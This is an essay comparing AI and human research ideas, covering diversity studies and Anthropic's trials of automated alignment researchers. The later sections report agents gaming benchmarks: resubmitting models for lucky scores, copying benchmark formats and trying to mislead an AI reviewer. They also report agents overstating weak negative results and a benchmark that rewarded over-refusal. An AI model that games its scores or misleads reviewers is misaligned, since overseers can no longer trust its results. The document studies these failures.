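Most of these studies turn each idea into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between two ideas is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. Researchers can measure diversity by averaging this distance over all pairs of ideas, estimating how much of the embedding space the ideas cover, or sorting the ideas into categories and calculating how evenly they are spread.

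Which of two lists counts as more varied can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose a repetitive list has five copies of one idea and five copies of an unrelated one, at a distance of 1 from the first. A varied list has ten different ideas, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other. The repetitive list has the higher average distance, 0.56 compared with 0.5, even though it contains only two distinct ideas. A team therefore cannot use a gap in average distance to work out how many directions a list has missed.

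### Ideas that start from five papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 AI-written ideas from 155 research areas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and economics. They formed the areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. From each area they drew sets of five related papers from 2020 to 2025 ("seed papers"). They gave the titles and abstracts to AI agents and asked each agent to propose one idea.

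The study tested five agent systems. One wrote an idea in a single step, while the others revised their ideas, planned in stages, simulated a discussion between a postdoc and a doctoral student, or ran tournaments between rival hypotheses. All but the single-step system could search for more papers, but only ones that already existed when the seed papers came out. All five had instructions to propose novel ideas.

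A language model then summarised the research question and method of every idea and every human paper, so that differences in format would matter less. Tang and Yang compared the two in four ways:

- Breadth is the average distance between ideas from the same research area. The human comparison is a sample of the seed papers.
- Distance from the seed papers is how far an idea lies from the average embedding of its five seed papers. The human comparison is later papers that cite at least one of the five.
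- Overlap with next year's topics is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year (the top 10%) that also appear among the ideas. The human comparison is again the later papers.
- The citation score is the average citation record of the 20 published papers closest to an idea, adjusted for research area and year.

| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4's ideas | Human papers for GPT-5.4's runs |
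|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Overlap with next year's topics | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less broad than the seed papers overall, and were less broad in every field except mathematics. They stayed about a fifth closer to their starting point than the later human papers. The citation score is a weaker measure, because among human papers its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155.

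Four open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, small by current standards, wrote about 99% of the ideas. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with seed papers from 2022. It matched the human papers on the citation score but had the least breadth of the five models. Small model size therefore does not explain the lack of breadth, although one larger model tested on one year's papers is weak evidence about what the best models would do. GPT-5.4's overlap is low partly because Tang and Yang pooled the keywords of all its ideas, and a smaller set of ideas covers fewer keywords.

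Combining ideas from different agent systems increased variety somewhat. These ideas were 0.572 apart on average, 40% of the way from the AI figure to the human one. The simulated postdoc and student, whose instructions asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before", came closest to the later human papers in distance from the seed papers (0.382). But their ideas were also the most similar to each other, with the lowest breadth of the five systems (0.541).

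The design of the comparison may explain part of both gaps. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie between them, so a set of such ideas will tend to be less spread out than the seed papers. People who had to combine the same five papers might also have produced a narrower set. A later paper may cite just one of the five, and only in passing, which would put it further from their average. The people who wrote it could also read newer work than the AI agents could.

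Tang and Yang also had language models check which parts of each idea were new. Only 10.5% of ideas had a research question that was not in the seed papers, while 90.4% had a new method. This suggests that an AI that starts from a few papers will mostly propose new ways to study the questions in those papers. But Tang and Yang did not report the same figures for human papers, so the result does not show that people change the question more often.

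### A preference for connecting existing work

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared human and AI ideas by kind instead of by topic. They took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works behind it. Nine AI models then received the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed an idea.

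Another model sorted every idea by its motive and its method, using seven categories for each. Motives included a contradiction, a missing explanation and a risk of failure. Methods included formal derivation, building an artefact and combining existing approaches. The model's labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a test set of 150 papers, though they had also used these papers to develop the categories.

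| | Human papers | Nine AI models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: synthesise or unify approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across motives | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Evenness here is normalised entropy, which is 1 if a source uses all seven categories equally often and 0 if it uses only one. A source with half its ideas in one category and the rest spread equally over the other six would score 0.82. All nine models scored below 0.82 on motives, so they also favoured some categories among their remaining ideas.

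In a closer analysis of two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main operation in 1% of the models' ideas and 9% of the human ones. In alignment research, for example, a typical AI suggestion might be to combine two existing methods for detecting deception, while a person might ask why one method fails on long conversations and replace the part responsible.

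Giving the models more information or more reasoning did not bring their ideas closer to the human pattern. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved slightly further from it. With extended reasoning, the share of ideas that connected separate work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two models' ideas from the same earlier works resembled each other (similarity 0.83) more than they resembled the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). A team that asks a second model for ideas may therefore get less variety than it expects.

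The model that labelled the ideas rated those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as less generic and slightly more specific than the human ones. A reader who judged the AI ideas one at a time might find nothing wrong, because their narrowness shows only across many ideas.

The task itself may encourage this preference. The prompt gave the models a handful of related papers and told them to look for gaps across the set, which favors ideas that connect the papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other wordings, but the models still started from a set of papers. The scientists who wrote the human papers had not started from that set and, as the researchers acknowledge, could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of experience.

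### Broad directions and specific approaches

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI proposals anticipate what a research community does next. They collected the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026.

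They scored how closely the proposals matched the papers in citations and ideas. For a baseline, they scored how closely the 2026 papers matched each other. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. When the researchers increased two models' output from 300 proposals to as many as there were human papers, up to 17 times more, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

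Coverage of broad directions was much better, but only if the researchers assigned topics. Zhong and colleagues labelled each document in automated research with the task it addressed and the method it used, then counted the distinct labels in the 2026 papers and in equally large sets of proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Source | Different tasks | Different methods | Different task–method pairs |
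|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2026 | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| AI, told only the research area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| AI, shown the area's most common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| AI, with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| AI, with an assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

Agents that chose their own topics concentrated on a few tasks, even when they could see which other tasks were common in the area. Assigning them topics led to a wider range of tasks. Zhong and colleagues took the topics from the existing literature, so part of the variety came from people's earlier choices. A team could do something similar by listing the main directions itself and asking an AI for projects in each.

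Even the agents with the best coverage combined tasks and methods differently from people. They used more distinct task-method pairs than the 2026 papers did, but those pairs accounted for only about half of the human work. Their specific ideas matched human ones even less often. Zhong and colleagues broke each idea into parts and calculated how often a 2026 paper had a counterpart among the AI proposals and how often it had one among the other 2026 papers.

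| Part of the idea (automated research) | Counterpart in other 2026 papers | Counterpart in proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with topics and access to other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 3.1% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 4.2% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI agents find the directions a community pursues but not its concrete approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did have a larger relative gap on approaches than on specific problems, but it matched specific problems only about a sixth as often as other papers did. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on every part. The agents therefore succeeded in finding broad labels for tasks and methods, but not the particular problems within them.

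A low match could also mean that the AI had found good projects that people had overlooked. To check, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers scored 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was larger for expected success (71 against 50) and smaller for presentation (63 against 58). Proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points below the papers on expected success, and those with one scored 15 points below. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

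Several details weaken this conclusion. Matched and unmatched proposals both trailed the papers by about 11 points overall. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the assessment was not truly blind. Matching what people later publish is also a poor guide to quality, because Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings.

### Why the studies differ about directions

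Tang and Yang's agents rarely left the research questions they started with, whereas some agents in IdeaTaste covered nearly as many tasks as a whole field. Much of this difference comes from what the agents received. Tang and Yang's agents were given five related papers, which largely fix the question, while those in IdeaTaste were given a topic and access to tens of thousands of papers, which leave a wide choice. When the agents in IdeaTaste had no assigned topic, they also covered a narrow range of tasks.

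The studies also use different units to compare ideas. Suppose a person and an AI both propose to detect deception by examining a model's internal activity. The person wants to explain why a detector fails on new models, and the AI wants to combine two detectors. IdeaTaste could give both projects the same task and method labels and count them as one direction. The embeddings in Tang and Yang's study could place them some distance apart, and the categories used by Chen, Zhao and Cohan would separate them by motive. An AI might therefore cover every heading on a team's list and still miss most of the projects the team would have listed there.

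The three studies agree more closely about methods. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas usually add a method that the seed papers lack. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that the added method is often a combination of existing ones, and Zhong and colleagues found that it is seldom the approach people go on to use. People who want an AI-written list to include explanations, measurements or tests of assumptions may have to ask for each separately, though none of the studies tested whether that works.

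### Experiments on creativity in general

Psychologists and computer scientists have compared AI and human ideas on other tasks, such as finding unusual uses for a brick. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) combined 115 effect sizes from 17 such studies and found a small advantage for AI that could have been due to chance. A few studies with very large effects accounted for AI ideas seeming more original.

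Dolan (2025) reported in PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* that the judges in these studies did not know who had written each idea, and that the AI models went up to GPT-4 and Claude. De Rooij and Biskjaer told him that a model may produce the "most likely creative idea", meaning one that is no longer unusual because people have often called it creative.

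*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a similar result across 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The difference between AI and people was −0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16). AI did much better than laypeople (+0.92) but slightly worse than academics (−0.22), although most of those academics took general creativity tests rather than proposing research. The overall result is also fragile, since a standard correction for missing studies changed it to +0.36 in favour of AI.

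People who worked with AI produced somewhat more creative ideas than people who worked alone (+0.27), but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. The diversity estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies. Academics' ideas were no more creative with AI, and their diversity fell the most.

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a larger review of 19 studies with 61 effect sizes, found a smaller loss of diversity, 0.33 standard deviations. If diversity scores follow a normal distribution, the average result with AI is less diverse than about 63% of results without it, compared with 81% under Holzner and colleagues' estimate. The larger review is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making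 human creative output more uniform*.

These reviews suggest that comparing ideas one at a time can miss how similar they are. An AI's ideas may be as good as people's on average, but if they are more alike, the best one a team can choose will usually be worse.

### The order in which options appear

When a person or model stops listing options also affects what the list contains. People's most unusual options typically come last, after their best ones, according to earlier research cited in *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs*. The paper compares how similar in meaning successive options are in lists from people and language models. People moved fairly steadily from one group of related options to the next. GPT-3 kept returning to groups it had already covered, while GPT-4 returned less often than people and spent less time on each group.

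A team that stops after ten minutes may therefore get its best ordinary ideas but miss its unusual ones. A list from a model like GPT-4 could look broad because the model moves quickly between subjects, even if it explores none of them thoroughly. The comparison measured how similar the options were, not how good they were, so it doesn't show that a model's first suggestions are its best.

### AI use and the topics that scientists publish on

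AI can narrow a field even if it never proposes research options. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI methods. Most of the period predates large language models, and the common methods included support vector machines and neural networks for images. Scientists mainly used these tools to analyse data, not to think of projects.

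Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI papers collectively covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers took batches of papers with and without AI and measured the "diameter" of the region that each batch occupied in embedding space. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with each other 22% less in the work that followed AI papers.

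According to the paper's summary, AI adoption has shrunk the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. But the measurement compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up under 1% of the total, so it does not show that the range of topics across all of science has shrunk by that amount. The abstracts of AI papers also share technical vocabulary, which could place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

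Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for why AI papers concentrate on certain topics. How much scientists used AI in a topic was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, the impact of earlier work on it or funding priorities. Individual scientists did well by choosing problems that suited their tools. A research team using an AI that writes and runs experiments could do the same, gradually dropping projects the AI cannot help with, even if people had proposed every project.

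### Published papers as a stand-in for brainstorming

All three comparisons of research ideas rely on published papers. By the time a paper is published, its authors have usually dropped other ideas, run the experiments, revised the plan when something failed and satisfied reviewers. The AI ideas did not go through a comparable process. This probably explains part of the 20-point gap in expected success between AI proposals and papers in IdeaTaste, because projects that fail seldom become papers. Proposals that people wrote in an hour would probably also score lower than finished papers.

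The effect on diversity could be positive or negative. Reviewers and funders may reject unusual projects, so published work may be narrower than the ideas people mention in conversation. But a field's papers come from thousands of people with different training, while a team has only a few members. In Gettys's parking experiments, a typical participant listed only about a tenth of the good actions in the pooled answers. An AI list that is 7.5% narrower than a field's papers might still be broader than any list a single team would write.

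None of the three studies covered alignment research specifically. Much of that field's discussion takes place in online posts and internal documents, so published papers would be an even less complete record of the options its researchers consider.

One study in Holzner and colleagues' review comes closer to a fair comparison. Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas that natural language processing researchers wrote for the study. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's summary is that the AI's ideas seemed very novel but were often less feasible. Zhong and colleagues add that the AI's advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. But the experts rated the ideas one at a time, so their ratings do not show how many of the researchers' ideas would have been missing from an AI-written list.

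## Trials of automated alignment researchers against human ideas

Experts and AI judges often disagree about untested proposals, so ratings are weak evidence of whether people or AI systems have better research ideas. Researchers working with Anthropic have twice avoided ratings by choosing alignment problems they call outcome-gradable, meaning that a fixed test can score the result without expert judgement. Teams of AI agents, which the researchers call automated alignment researchers, proposed methods, trained models with them and saw the scores. The researchers then compared the best results with those of methods that people had tuned or proposed.

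### Nine agents on one problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supply the answers. People may face a similar problem later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model with about 4 billion parameters learned to predict which of two chat replies was better. A model with half a billion parameters labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong.

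A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. It scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that got it to 75% would score 0.75, because it recovered 15 of the 20 points.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

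The two scores come from different tasks. The researchers adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, so the trial did not compare human ideas with AI ideas. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents choose methods using the test data.

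Results on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the trial, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, and that the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The method gained half a point, which was within the range of chance, and the researchers suspect they adapted it poorly.

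### Who wrote the starting directions

Wen and colleagues also compared two teams of nine agents, one in which each agent received a different starting direction and one in which none did. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, but the other team still scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

The researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. They measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when all nine agents work in the same family and about 3.2 bits when each works in a different one. Agents given no directions soon gathered in a few families, particularly self-training, while agents given directions kept exploring a wider range.

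People set these directions. Anthropic reports that its researchers pointed one agent towards interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another towards reweighting the training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, describes a human assigning each agent a short and deliberately vague direction. Neither account rules out that a model helped think of the directions, but Wen and colleagues contrast them with a pool of ideas that Claude wrote, which implies that people came up with them.

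The agents did much worse when they were given a pool of specific research ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Others sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time. This finding comes from smaller development runs. It also doesn't show whether the pool did worse because its ideas were specific or because an AI wrote them, since the directions it was compared with were vague and written by people.

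The main comparison is limited too, since it had only one team with directions and one without. Agents in a team shared their findings, so nine agents are not nine independent tests, and some of the difference between the teams may be luck.

People chose the directions, which Clark calls the only meaningful human role in the research, but they also chose the problem, prepared the data, defined the score and disqualified results that the agents had obtained by cheating. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and it ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of the agents' ways of cheating.

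Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had narrowed the list of directions before the trial, they might have removed some that worked.

### Thirty human ideas for seven alignment failures

The second trial, from August 2026, included ideas that people wrote specifically for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of sticking to the truth). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of an open model with at most about 7 billion parameters.

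Four other agents first surveyed the published literature. The five agents then repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted the score to a shared forum and leaderboard.

Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average is 53%. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

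For the human baseline, 28 researchers wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal, and the trial's researchers then implemented it and trained the model with three random seeds.

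The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents passed that idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the behaviours, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. The agents took 8.6 hours on average to pass the human idea on the other four, which implies an average of about 3.5 hours on the first three.

The people who wrote the ideas never saw a score and could not revise anything, which is a serious handicap when failing one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. An agent that scored zero could change a setting and train again, but a human's method that was slightly too weak or too strong stayed at zero. One researcher anticipated this and included instructions for training further if the first attempt had too little effect. Some of the human zeros may therefore reflect poor settings rather than poor ideas.

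The agents also had many more attempts, with their figure being the best of about 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per behaviour. If both came from the same normal distribution, the earlier formula for the best of *n* projects would put the best of 150 at 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four at 1.0. The agents would come out well ahead without having better ideas, and the optimizer's curse would inflate their measured lead further. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this upward bias, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison because the people could not revise their ideas.

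An earlier version of their paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, and the abstract now describes the human methods as "one-shot".

On all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, so the agents' methods did not score well just by luck. However, the evidence that they beat human ideas comes from the benchmarks that the agents were optimising for.

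### Runs that started from a human idea

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 new runs, the agents received one researcher's proposal, with instructions to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to a different mechanism only if that clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

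The agents that chose for themselves still had access to human ideas, because both groups read the survey of published research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their comparison tests only whether it matters if a person or the agent sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. The survey seemed useful. In a test on sycophancy, agents given the survey closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

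A researcher's proposal adds little if the agents would have reached the same idea from the survey. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same central mechanism. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question, with training targets taken from the model's own answers.

AI judges, which are unreliable on novelty, also rated the human ideas as no more original than the agents' winning methods. On a scale from 1 to 100, the agents' winning methods scored 39 for novelty on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. When the researchers let agents train only methods that an AI judge found surprising, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In an open-ended audit, the new winner for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the new winner for sycophancy was worse.

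The researchers also tested whether a team benefits from having several human ideas at once. This trial was on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams with a different idea for each agent began with more variety than those with one shared idea, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the figure for eleven methods when ten belong to the same family. The teams with no human idea finished highest, but by less than the margin of error.

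### Why directions helped in only one trial

The two trials seem to disagree about whether people should set the agents' directions, but they differed in several ways.

| | Weak-to-strong trial | August trial |
|---|---|---|
| What people gave the agents | A short, vague direction for each agent | A complete written proposal |
| What all agents received | Some background knowledge and code for earlier methods | A survey of published methods |
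| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Size of the comparison | One team with directions, one without | 30 runs with a human idea, 30 without |
| Variety of methods | Stayed higher with directions | Fell to a low level with or without human ideas (jailbreak test) |
| Effect on the score | Faster progress and a higher final score | No clear effect |

The level of detail probably explains part of the difference. An agent given a vague direction can look for the method that works best in that area, while a complete proposal ties its first attempts to one method. In the weak-to-strong development runs, specific ideas also did worse than vague directions.

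How well the published methods work may matter as much, since concentrating on one family of methods does little harm if it is a good one. Earlier methods for weak-to-strong supervision scored only 0.23 after careful tuning, so agents that followed familiar methods had a lot to gain from trying something else. In the August trial, familiar methods often worked. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Across the ten behaviours, teams that explored more widely did not score higher. For jailbreaks and overconfident answers, the agents also switched to a different training method once it performed better.

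Agents that see one another's results tend to converge even if they start far apart. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyzed 10,000 experiments and found this with two agents that shared a leaderboard. A measure of how differently they explored fell from 0.48 to about 0.13 as both moved to the same winning model design. Sharing may still be worth the loss of variety. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the shared forum in a sycophancy run, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though each figure comes from one run.

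A team may also fail to notice that its agents have converged. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) tracked a research agent's code changes over 300 steps. The entropy of the changes fell by about a third, equivalent to going from about six equally common kinds of change to about three. But a measure of surface diversity hardly moved, so a team monitoring only that measure would have missed the convergence.

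The August trial had no group with vague human directions, and adding one would be the clearest way to settle the disagreement. For now, the weak-to-strong result suggests that vague directions can help when the familiar methods are poor. The August result suggests that detailed human proposals add little when those methods are good. The evidence for the August result is stronger because that comparison was much larger.

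### Ideas, hours and cost

These agents can test methods faster and more cheaply than people can. The next table uses the August figures and assumes that the researchers spent all eight hours on each idea and the five agents worked for the full 48 hours.

| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per behaviour | About 4 | About 150 |
| Working hours per idea | 8 | 1.6 |
| Cost per working hour | $150 | About $4 |
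| Cost per idea | $1,200 | About $6.40 |
| Cost per behaviour | About $5,100 | About $960 |

The agents needed 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea. If that is elapsed time, the five agents worked about 32 hours in total, which cost about $130.

The $4 covers only the use of the language model. Training 150 methods for half an hour each also takes 75 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about six hours to train four human ideas three times each. In the weak-to-strong trial, an agent-hour cost $22, including computing. At that rate, 240 hours of agent work would cost about $5,300, slightly more than the researchers' time. The August agents ran shorter training jobs, so they probably cost less. Neither set of figures includes the time people spent building the benchmarks.

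The agents' lead is much smaller in listing research directions. Most of their 150 methods were variations on one or two approaches, so the list may contain very few directions. Directions are also quicker to write than complete proposals. In the weak-to-strong trial, nine short directions guided 800 agent-hours of work, about one for every 90 hours. The researchers did not report how long the directions took to write, but suggesting that an agent try interpretability tools takes minutes. People brainstorming without AI could therefore propose directions as fast as agents, though they could not propose and test methods as fast.

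### The problems and the tests

In both trials, people chose the problems and the tests, and a poor choice of test could make the agents' work useless. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had one team optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks of the same behaviour, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three teams that each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark made large gains on their own benchmark but, on average, almost none on those they had not seen.

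A single benchmark can also reward a bad solution. On the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, methods that failed a check on whether the model still answered harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed only 28.6%. If the researchers had left out this check, the agents would have had an incentive to propose models that refuse too much. A missing test thus has much the same effect as the forgotten objectives in earlier experiments, because nobody looks for options that would pass it.

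People also had to check for cheating. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as results.

The researchers also ran a test closer to a company's own work. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% may overstate its success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that, in general, people should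 choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

### Research that no test can score

That division of labour depends on having a good test, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, where people agree on the answer even though few could write exact rules for it. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

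Bowkis and colleagues focus on two of the hard tasks: deciding what an experiment implies about how a model will behave in use, and combining many results into one estimate of risk. In a footnote they add another, steering a body of research, which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together are broad enough. Checking an AI-written list of research directions is a task of this kind.

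The argument applies even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging research. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages mistakes that reviewers notice but not those they miss. Agents that share training data and weights are also likely to make similar mistakes, and they produce more work than people can read carefully. Later experiments would expose these errors in many sciences, but in alignment, a mistaken conclusion that a model is safe could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

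Shared errors are especially dangerous when people combine results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If they all relied on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 20%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without running an experiment. They accept that human research also contains errors and that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch. They expect the errors to become harder to spot as agents take on harder tasks, but they do not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones.

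The argument also limits Anthropic's suggestion, based on the weak-to-strong trial, that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. That is plausible when a test identifies the best of 150 methods. Without a test, someone has to choose, and a long list that people judge badly can be less useful than a short one that they judge well. Anthropic itself expects that evaluating results may replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck.

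Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents for fuzzier tasks. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation one of the two leading approaches, but they point out that developers cannot confirm it has worked unless they can already evaluate the fuzzy task.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no fixed test could score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the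 agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewers' confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. The agents failed mainly by testing their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dismissing those hypotheses, and presenting the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

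For this kind of research, the agents were better at generating options than at judging them. AI reviewers were more useful as critics, raising many of the problems that human reviewers later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. The AI reviewers also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

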